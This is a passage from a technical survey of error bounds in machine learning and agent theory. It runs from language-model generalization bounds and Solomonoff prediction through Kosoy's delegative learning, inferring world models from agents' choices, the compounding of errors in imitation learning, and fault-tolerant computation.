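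The complexity C is essentially the rounded model's size in bits, converted to nats and divided by the number of training tokens. At three bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound allows the following gap between the modified model's loss on new tokens and the original model's training loss.

| Term | Typical size, nats per token | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
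| C × the loss of random guessing | 1.22 | Constant |
| Cost of mixing in random guesses, √(2C) | 0.47 | Constant |
| Loss from rounding the parameters | 0.10 | Shrinks |
| Variation in the loss from token to token, times √C | 0.03 | Shrinks |

The bound on the gap totals about 1.8 nats. Adding the training loss of about 2 gives an upper bound of about 3.8 on the loss. Random guessing has a loss of about 11, so the bound is not vacuous, but 1.8 nats is far more than the real gap, which is very small. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing evenly among about 45.

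The terms that shrink make up only about 7% of the total, so most of the bound doesn't explain why larger models would generalize better. Finzi and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that C itself falls with scale. They estimated how much information a model absorbs from its training data by adding up how far its loss during training exceeded its final loss. In the Pythia family of open models, this estimate grew only roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives a complexity that shrinks as models grow. The resulting bound is looser than the first at the sizes they tested, but it improves steadily with scale. Extrapolation suggests that its complexity estimate would fall below the first bound's at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

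They also call the √(2C) term pessimistic and expect a better proof to remove it. Removing it would affect the predicted rate, because that term would become the largest for very large models. They take the usual shape of training curves as given, and their argument covers only the prediction of the next token in existing text, not the quality of what a model writes. Even so, readers can see which term to improve and which measurements would count against the explanation.

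### Why no bound is tight everywhere

The failures that Jiang and colleagues found did not rule out a better measure that is close to the true error for every algorithm and data source. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call such a bound uniformly tight in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. Overparameterized models have too little data to determine the right classifier, and the paper proves that no bound is uniformly tight for them without assumptions about the data or the algorithm.

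The idea of the proof is to compare two situations with the same training data. In both, the class can label d points in every possible way, the training set covers at most half of them, and the algorithm returns a classifier h that fits every training label. In the first situation, h is the rule that generated the labels, so its true error is 0. In the second, coin tosses decided the labels of the remaining points, so the true error of h is at least about 1/4, by the argument that shows why the VC dimension must be finite. A bound that depends only on h and the training set has the same value in both situations, so it must differ from the true error by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

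The same reasoning shows that no measure computed only from h and the training set can rank networks correctly for every data source. Any such measure has the same value in the two situations, even though the errors differ.

Using a full description of the algorithm helps only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of rules well, no bound for it can be tight on every data source. In one example with 11 possible labels, the true error is always either 0 or 10/11. For every estimate, there is a data source on which it misses by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, which is hardly better than choosing between the two values at random.

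The scope of these theorems is debated. Gastpar and colleagues hold that bounds based on spectral norms, path norms and sharpness all fall under the first result when applied to large networks. They acknowledge that some published bounds may depend on the algorithm or the data in ways that exempt them, and that some practical cases may not fit their definition of overparameterized. Finzi and colleagues' models are plausibly one such case. The rounded models have three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is far too few bits to fit arbitrary labels.

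Another reply is that uniform tightness isn't important, because people can check whether a bound is tight for the model they have. This works for anyone with fresh test data, but the same data gives them an estimate of the error, so they no longer need the bound for that. Designers don't need uniform tightness either, since they usually compare models on one kind of data, but they do need to know on which kind a bound is tight. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterized models specify the data sources on which it should be tight, or state an assumption about the algorithm that rules out the conflict.

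## Error bounds in formal theories of agents

Error bounds for classifiers assume a fixed source of data, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. Theorists have proved error bounds for agents, though each proof leaves out some part of embeddedness.

### Solomonoff prediction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next bit of a sequence. It considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and combines their predictions, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count more. AIXI uses predictions of this kind to choose its actions.

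Suppose a computable rule μ gives the true probability of each next bit, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. At each step, let e be the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability. Then

expected total of e² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states the bound with the factor of one half, while *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The bounds differ by a factor of two because the *Treatise* adds the squared errors for both possible next bits, which are equal when the predicted probabilities sum to 1.

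The bound holds because the mixture includes μ with weight 2^−K(μ), so it gives every sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times the sequence's true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence is. This logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and each term has an expected value of at least 2e². Dividing by 2 gives the bound. As *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains, the argument works for any mixture that includes the true rule, with ln(1/weight) in place of K(μ) ln 2.

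If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. An error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of steps with errors that large is at most about 34,700. This is a tiny share of a billion steps, but the bound doesn't show when the errors occur. A short program can output a trillion zeros and then start a complicated pattern, so a long run of good predictions doesn't prove that the large errors are over.

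Suppose the sequence has no randomness and the predictor always guesses the likelier bit. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that favoured the wrong bit drop out. The right program keeps its weight of 2^−1000, so there can be at most 1,000 wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of the program's length.

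In a noisy sequence, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that Solomonoff's original error estimate did not satisfactorily limit how many more mistakes his method would make. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* limits the expected number of extra mistakes to

K(μ) ln 4 + √(2 × E × K(μ) × ln 16)

where E is the expected number of mistakes by the predictor that knows μ. If K(μ) is 1,000 and E is 100,000 over a million steps, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 24,900 more.

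No prediction method can remove the dependence on K(μ). Suppose coin tosses fix the first 1,000 bits of a sequence and all later bits are 0. Every such sequence has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, which lists the first 1,000 and then outputs 0s. Any predictor's squared error on a coin toss averages at least 1/4, so for some of these sequences the total squared error is at least 250, not far below the upper limit of about 347.

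But K(μ) is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for the environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these keep running with no sign of whether they will ever produce the right output, and no algorithm can decide all such cases. Any known program for the environment gives an upper bound on K(μ), but someone who had such a program could use it to predict directly.

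K(μ) also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Switching languages changes K(μ) by at most the length of a translator between them, but a million-bit translator could raise the limit from 347 to about 347,000. A designer could pick a language that describes a chosen environment in one bit, much like Bousquet's phone number. The method eventually succeeds with any universal machine, so the choice affects only how long it might take to succeed.

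The proof also requires the environment to be in the agent's class, which here means that some program can compute the environment's probabilities. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so a world that contained it and responded to its outputs would generally be uncomputable too, and therefore outside the class. A computable agent with a limited set of hypotheses has a similar problem, because it would need a hypothesis that describes a world larger than itself.

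An embedded agent can at best learn some of the patterns in its world. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied sequences in which only some bits follow a computable pattern, such as one where an unpredictable bit always appears twice in a row. They proved that the error on the predictable bits tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that the bound on the total squared error is exponential in the length of the pattern's program. For a pattern whose program is 1,000 bits long, that bound is too large to be useful as a number. They prove a polynomial bound instead when the classification rules must run within a fixed time limit.

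### Logical induction

Solomonoff's method assumes that the predictor knows what every program will output, which no real reasoner does. For example, someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π should give it about a 10% chance of being a 7, even though the digit is already determined and observing the world wouldn't help them find it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow process proves theorems while trading programs buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. A logical inductor is a series of daily prices that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit. The paper proves that an algorithm can compute such prices.

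Several guarantees follow from this criterion. Each price converges, because a trader could exploit a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents by buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probabilities are consistent with one another.

A logical inductor also learns patterns faster than the process can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but its running time grows rapidly with the size of the input, and there is no general proof of the pattern. The only way to prove that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 may be to run the program, which could take far more than n days. The inductor will still learn to give this claim a probability close to 1 by day n.

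This guarantee holds only after some day N, and the theorem sets no limit on N. No computable function can provide, for every sentence and every tolerance, a day by which the price is within that tolerance of its final value. Such a function would give, for any given sentence, a day on which its price is at least 75 cents if it is a theorem and at most 25 cents if it is refutable. Looking up the price on that day would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do for a consistent theory that can describe computation.

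This result rules out a computable rate for all sentences at once, but not for narrower families of sentences. The criterion alone gives no guarantee for any particular day, because a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. For example, a logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first trillion days.

Solomonoff's bound gives a number because each error uses up part of a fixed total, K(μ) ln 2. Under the logical induction criterion, a trader who gains 10 cents from every underpriced theorem can't do so forever, but the criterion doesn't specify a limit on the trader's total profit. The number of large pricing errors is therefore finite, but with no stated limit.

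The construction still offers design guidance, especially for agents that reason about themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues require trades to change continuously with the price, which ensures that a balancing price exists.

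Logical induction handles two parts of embeddedness, namely self-reference and limited knowledge of logical consequences. It doesn't cover action, because the algorithm makes no decisions, even about what to think about next. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that it uses its resources inefficiently and has "poor convergence bounds".

### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

An agent that acts can make a mistake that no later learning will repair. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates this with two possible worlds. In the first, the agent earns one point per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns nothing forever. In the second, the roles of the two actions are swapped.

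Suppose 1,000 points are at stake after the first action, and the agent takes action a with probability q. It has no evidence yet about which world it is in. Its expected regret is at least 1,000 × (1 − q) in the first world and 1,000 × q in the second. These bounds add up to 1,000, so any learner has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of the worlds, however long it runs. With a million points at stake, it would be at least 500,000.

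Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring the loss that a trap causes in later episodes. Kosoy warns that algorithms designed for episodic bounds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This is unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot that engineers cannot train reliably in simulation.

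Kosoy solves this by letting the agent delegate a decision to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. In the two-world example, the agent delegates once, sees which action the advisor takes, and copies it from then on.

In the general algorithm, the agent considers N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It regularly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take the same action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action is safe. Otherwise the agent delegates, and learns from what happens. The bound on its regret, as a share of the maximum possible reward, is

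regret ≤ C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, and t reflects how much the agent can lose through recoverable mistakes. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent plans, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and must be close enough to 1. Kosoy doesn't specify the constant C, so a number can't be calculated from the formula as it stands.

If C is 1, with 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, the bound on regret falls to 0.1 only when the agent plans about 3.5 trillion steps ahead, or about 110,000 years at one step per second. The bound is roughly proportional to N^1.5, so a hundred times as many hypotheses would make it about a thousand times larger.

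The bound on how often the agent needs help has a more encouraging form. Planning sixteen times as far ahead only doubles the bound on the number of delegations, while halving the bound on regret. In the same example, the theorem guarantees at most a 20% chance of more than 6.1 million delegations, or about one for every 560,000 steps of the planning horizon, and the agent may need far fewer.

The two-world example proves that some outside knowledge of traps is necessary, but it does not show that the powers in Kosoy's formula are. Kosoy expects other kinds of bounds to be possible, for example in terms of the number of states. The assumption of a perfectly safe advisor is also demanding. If an advisor had a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap at each delegation, the chance of at least one fatal mistake in 6.1 million delegations would be 99.8%.

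This setting deals with irreversible mistakes but still separates the agent from its world. The world is one of finitely many models, each with finitely many states. The agent sees the current state, and nothing in the world can alter the agent's program.

### Models that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's bound requires one of the N hypotheses to be exactly true. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any exact description of the physical world would be far beyond an agent's computing power. In their framework, a hypothesis gives each action a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a household robot could have a precise model of how objects move and a very loose one of how people behave. The actual distribution at each step can be any member of the set, and it can depend on what the agent has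 done.

Because of this imprecision, regret is measured against the best average reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose it guarantees an average of at least 0.7 from one action and at least 0.5 from another. The benchmark is then 0.7, so an agent that keeps getting 0.7 from the first action has no regret, even if the second actually yields 0.9.

A stricter benchmark can make learning hopeless. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. In the related field of smoothed online learning, the agent must compete with the best hypothesis in hindsight but knows the set of distributions in advance. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the imprecise setting has an easier benchmark but requires the agent to learn that set.

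The regret bound depends on how accurately the agent can estimate the world and on how well it can act on an imperfect estimate. A version of the decision-estimation coefficient measures the second factor. Roughly, this is the regret the agent could still incur with the best choice of action when it can't distinguish its estimate from hypotheses within a distance ε.

If the coefficient shrinks as some power of ε and the estimates are good enough, regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^a for any fixed a < 1. These conclusions hold even though the upper and lower bounds are far apart. When the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), which at a million rounds are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. A designer can't predict the regret from these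 bounds but can tell whether learning at a power-law rate is possible.

The estimation method is a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that gains wealth if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate is far from it. The total wealth is fixed, so the estimate can't be far off too often. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, is at most ln(2|H|/δ). For 2^1000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the bound is 697, close to the 693 that K(μ) ln 2 gives for a 1,000-bit program. Appel and Kosoy credit the market idea partly to earlier work by Garrabrant's group, whose theory gave no rates.

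They also derive a bound for tasks with S states and A actions, run for T episodes of H steps each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is at most √(H²S³AT). With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, and rewards scaled so that an episode is worth about 1, the bound on average regret per episode is 2,000/√T, which falls to 0.1 after 400 million episodes.

An earlier bound for this setting has a worse rate, with regret per episode shrinking as T^(−1/3), but depends less on the number of states. On the same scale, it reaches 0.1 after only 100 million episodes. The newer bound is better for stricter targets, reaching 0.01 after 40 billion episodes instead of 100 billion. A designer who compared only the rates would miss that the earlier bound is better for looser targets.

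Imprecise models let an agent be smaller than its world, but they don't solve the problem of traps. A true hypothesis must hold in every round, whatever happened earlier. If an action could lead to a permanent trap, the hypothesis would have to allow for the trap's rewards in every round, so the guaranteed reward would fall to whatever the agent could earn in the trap. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match its √T rate.

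### Inferring a world model from an agent's choices

Given the Touchette–Lloyd limit, a researcher might be able to infer what an agent knows from its effects on the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer it from the agent's choices between goals. They prove that if an agent is competent, its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) contains an approximate model of its environment.

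The environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes an action in a given state, the next state is random, with a fixed probability p for each outcome. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate every p with an error of at most

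√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to do one of two things:

- take action a first, then press the lever 50 times and see the door open at most k times
- take action b first, then press the lever 50 times and see the door open more than k times

Each press takes two sub-goals, so the depth is 101. The agent's first action shows which bet it has chosen. We raise k from 0 to 50 to find the value at which the agent switches bets. This value must be close to the typical number of openings.

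Let p be 0.3 and δ be 0.1. At k = 14, the first option can succeed with probability 0.45 and the second with 0.55. The ratio is below 1 − δ = 0.9, so a competent agent must choose the second. At k = 15, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, so it must choose the first. The switch at 15 gives an estimate of 15/50, which equals p, although the theorem allows an error of 0.068. The bound is loose here because its proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance.

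At a fixed failure rate, making the goals about four times as deep halves the bound. The error shrinks faster with depth for a nearly perfect agent, for which it is of order δ/√n + 1/n. Rare events are harder to estimate. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Estimating that probability to within 10% would require a depth of about 222,000, so a competent agent may know very little about rare disasters.

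Richens and colleagues also proved that an observer can't infer any limit on the transition probabilities from how an agent pursues goals about only the next state. If all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for such goals, and the observer can't rule out that possibility from the agent's behavior.

They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents learned from each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The recovered probabilities had these average errors.

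| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked, and its error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04.

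For a given agent, deeper questions stopped reducing the error after about depth 50. The remaining error probably came from the agent itself. After 10,000 steps, it had seen each combination of state and action about 100 times, which leaves a typical sampling error of 0.03 for an outcome with probability 0.2. These agents also planned with an explicit model of the environment, although the method had no access to it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract an existing model, but doesn't test whether agents trained without a model develop one.

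*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can randomize their actions. The extension requires a failure rate below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets achieves at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. In the lever example, the bound rises from 0.068 to 0.113.

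The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive". The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it, and moving at random is optimal after the first action. The agent needs to know the probability only to pick the better bet. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

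Another extension uses simpler goals. Each bet in the lever example covers 2^50 possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes compares just two sequences, such as 15 openings in a row against 50 failures in a row, and obtains an error of order (log n)/n, which proves that the 1/√n rate is not inherent in the problem. With the constants in the two proofs, however, the new bound for a perfect agent is smaller than the old one only above about 900 lever presses when p is 0.3.

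The simpler goals would also be almost impossible to test. With p = 0.3, the chance of 50 failures in a row is about two in 100 million, so measuring how close an agent came to this success rate would take an enormous number of trials.

Richens and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out Kosoy's traps, and that the environment's rules never change. They also assume that the agent is outside the environment and has unlimited time. For an embedded agent, the theorem's contrapositive is more useful. An agent too small to store accurate probabilities for its whole world can't be competent at all deep goals in it. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem concerns only what information the policy contains, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

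### Which inputs are measurable

The proofs establish different kinds of necessity, and the inputs also differ in how easily a developer could obtain them.

| Result | What is proved necessary | What a developer could measure or calculate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prediction | Error of order K(μ) in the worst case | The length of a known program for the environment | K(μ), and whether the environment is computable |
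| Logical induction | No computable convergence rate for all sentences | Today's prices | When a given price will settle |
| Delegative learning | Outside knowledge about traps | The number of delegations | The constant C, and whether the advisor is always safe |
| Imprecise models | A coefficient that shrinks as a power of ε, for power-law learning | The numbers of states, actions and steps in a designed task | Whether any hypothesis holds in every round |
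| World models | Goals that look beyond the next state | Success rates on chosen goals | The failure rate on every goal |

No row contains everything a developer needs to calculate a guarantee for an agent in the open world. For these theories, Shah's doubt about useful numbers is justified so far. The necessity results are still useful for design because they show which approaches can't work, such as learning to avoid unknown traps by trial and error.

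The world-model theorem comes closest to having measurable inputs, because a developer could bound an agent's failure rate by running the agent, without already knowing the environment. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an agent that wins 60% of its bets has a failure rate of at most 0.4 on them.

These runs would make the bound unnecessary for the transition they cover, as fresh test data would for a classifier. A hundred trials of 50 lever presses provide 5,000 observations of the door, enough to estimate p = 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.006. The theorem would add information only about transitions the developer had not tested, and only if success on the tested goals were good evidence of competence on the untested ones.

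## How errors grow when one theory is built on another

A developer who can't get a number from a theory of agents might still try to build on the theory, and Shah's original objection was about this. Software engineers stack abstractions, so someone who writes x + y in Python can ignore the machine code that does the addition, and the designers of a search engine can ignore logic gates. Shah argued that this works only because each layer's predictions are almost always right. An imprecise theory can support conclusions "one level above" it. For example, natural selection directly implies that overusing antibiotics may make them less effective. But people can rarely build two or more levels on such a theory.

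Shah tentatively placed advanced AI at least two levels above MIRI's theories. The theories would first have to change how researchers do machine learning, and the new methods would then have to produce safe AI. riceissa calls these levels of "indirection" because the theories would influence machine learning without being part of it.

Filan replied that theories of management raise companies' productivity and that the theory of liberalism shaped successful governments, though these theories are inexact. Shah counted both examples as one level above the theory. Demski offered kin selection as a counterexample, since biologists built this substantial theory on the messy concept of reproductive fitness. Shah answered that a complicated quantity is no obstacle if people can estimate it well in practice.

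### Tolerating failures from the level below

Filan accepted part of Shah's argument. Each new level requires more of the levels beneath it, and if these requirements can fail independently, the chance that none fails drops exponentially. If a system has 100 parts that each work 99% of the time, all of them work only 37% of the time. Filan proposes designing the next level so that it doesn't need every part. A system that needs only 95 of the 100 works more than 99.9% of the time.

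A designer can choose that margin using a loose bound on the failure rate, but not a vacuous one, because then no margin would be large enough. If the designer knows only that each part fails at most 10% of the time, the system must tolerate 20 failures instead of 5 to be equally safe, which requires 15 more spare parts.

The post by riceissa defined a precise theory as one that scales to two or more levels. In a comment, David Manheim objected that every abstraction loses predictive power, even if the theory beneath it is exact. Newtonian physics predicts less precisely than quantum theory, but physicists can move between the two because they know how much precision they lose. In economics, by contrast, nobody can calculate how errors in a realistic psychological model affect predictions about markets. Manheim thought economists do better to assume that agents are rational, because they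 can begin to measure the errors this false assumption causes.

Logical induction does badly by this standard. Filan's own example of a tower of theories starts with logical induction, adds a decision theory that relies on it, and then an account of how several agents using that decision theory behave together. The logical induction criterion sets no limit on the number of large pricing errors, so the decision theorist doesn't know how many the decision theory must tolerate.

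### How a bound loosens from level to level

Even a good bound can become useless after a few levels. Suppose a theory has an error of at most e, and a proof shows that each level built on it multiplies the error by at most L. After k levels,

error ≤ e × Lᵏ

If e is 0.01 and L is 3, the bound after three levels is 0.27. If the true factor is 1.1, the true error is about 0.013, so the bound is about 20 times too large. The proof overstates the growth by a factor of about 2.7 at each level, and these factors multiply. After five levels the true error is about 0.016, but the bound is 2.43, which is vacuous for an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. Wilkinson's bound for elimination and the spectral bound for neural networks grow in the same way.

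The error stays bounded if L is less than 1. For example, if each level halves the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the total never exceeds 0.02, however many levels there are. For someone who wants to build many levels, whether L is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is tight.

### Learning to copy an expert

Imitation learning is a well-studied example of how errors can lead to more errors. Each step of a task starts from the situation that earlier steps created, although the steps are not levels of abstraction. In behavior cloning, the simplest method, a program records an expert at work and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. A mistake may then take the policy into a situation the expert never faced, where it has no training and is likely to make more mistakes.

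Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound for this effect in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If the policy errs at an average rate of ε per step in the situations the expert visits, and the loss on each step is at most 1, then its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. A policy can reach this limit if all its errors fall on the first step. It can then err on that step with probability Tε, and that one mistake can cause a loss of 1 on every step.

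With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000. This is the largest total loss possible over 1,000 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. But the danger it describes is real. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which a program that errs once per 1,000 steps in training would make about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps when it has to rely on its own earlier outputs.

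They designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to remove the extra factor of T. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the training data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. For the best policy found along the way,

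extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1 and the same values of ε and T, the main term is 1 instead of 1,000. If a mistake is irreversible, as in Kosoy's traps, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

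The ε in this formula is also harder to keep small because it is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations that the successive policies visited, which can be more varied than those the expert visited. The proof also assumes a well-behaved training loss and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Designers had learned which data were missing from a bound whose value was useless, and DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

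### How much of the T² was real

For years, the T² bound suggested that recordings alone were a poor way to learn long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the dependence on T came from how theorists measured error and from the loss used to train the policy.

The older argument combined two bounds, one on the average error per step and one on how much those errors can worsen overall performance. Each is tight in general, and their combination is tight for behavior cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions. But the combined bound applies only to that algorithm, and another might learn more from the same recordings. The bound therefore doesn't show that learning from recordings is inherently harder than ordinary classification, though that was a natural conclusion to draw.

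Foster and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models already train on this loss. The analysis then considers whole episodes and asks how likely the policy and the expert are to disagree at any point. Until they disagree, both follow the same path, so for a deterministic expert this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof never has to account for a change from the expert's situations to the policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

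lost reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear, although R equals T if every step can earn one point.

Suppose there are 2^1000 candidate policies, 100,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and δ = 0.05. The new bound limits the loss to 5.6% of the maximum reward. The older bound, even without its constant factor, is about seven times the maximum reward.

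The T²ε theorem is still correct. Someone who knows only the average error per step can't rule out quadratic growth, but training on whole episodes with the logarithmic loss controls more than that average. The new result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's exact policy and that the same policy apply at every step. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows with T, which restores the extra factor of T. If the expert acts randomly and every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations may still have to grow as T².

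Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to interactive methods such as DAgger. When the same policy is used at every step, no such method is guaranteed to improve on learning from recordings for every class of policies, even if mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help a great deal in some cases, such as when the expert's early actions are hard to imitate but later correction is easy. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss. The loss did increase with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex expert.

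*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) later reported that in its experiments, behavior cloning's error depended strongly on T, and DAgger's less so. It suggests that the main cause may be the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy, rather than a shortage of demonstrations. This fits a result by Foster and colleagues that, under one common definition of this mismatch between learner and expert, the factor of T returns for behavior cloning that measures error by counting wrong actions.

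Robots with continuous movements are a harder case. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the results that remove T are ill-suited to continuous control because they require estimates of the expert's policy that are infeasible there. According to the same paper, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that changing the learning procedure can't prevent errors from growing exponentially in this setting. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studied policies that round each action to one of a limited set. Its lower bound is of order T times the sum of the sampling error and the rounding error, so extra demonstrations can't remove the error due to rounding.

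Designers have again used a bad growth rate to find a remedy. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as 2^T if a policy uses only the current state. If the policy commits to k actions at a time and predicts each whole group well, the bound grows as (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps in groups of five, the factor falls from about a million to about 1,300. A policy that chooses each action from an older state gets the same reduction. The theoretical benefit therefore comes from predicting actions from past states and does not require the robot to commit to a group of actions.

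### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

DAgger reduces errors during training, but a machine can also correct them as it runs. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a computer can be reliable even if each of its components sometimes fails, including those that correct errors, as long as they fail rarely enough.

If a bit passes through 100 stages, each of which flips it 1% of the time, it comes out wrong 43% of the time. Now suppose there are three copies of the bit. At each stage, three separate voters each output the majority of the three copies, and each voter is wrong 1% of the time. The majority changes only if at least two voters fail at the same stage, which happens 0.03% of the time. After 100 stages the majority is wrong 2.9% of the time, and more copies would reduce this further.

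Quantum computers need such protection more than ordinary ones because their basic units, qubits, are easily disturbed. A quantum code spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, and a code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 errors. The extra qubits and operations introduce new faults. By the quantum threshold theorem, correction still reduces errors overall if the fault rate is below some threshold. *Level Reduction and the Quantum Threshold Theorem* credits the first proofs to Aharonov and Ben-Or, to Kitaev, and to Knill, Laflamme and Zurek. But most estimates of the threshold's value used a distance-3 code that the formal proofs did not cover.

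Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, supplied the missing proof. They replace each operation with a small circuit, or gadget, that acts on encoded qubits and corrects one error. It takes two faults to make a gadget fail. If the largest gadget, together with the correction steps just before it, has A pairs of places where two faults could occur, the failure probability is at most Aε², where ε is the fault rate of a single operation. The next level builds the same gadget out of gadgets, and so on. With ε₀ = 1/A, the failure probability at level k is at most

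ε₀ × (ε/ε₀)^(2^k)

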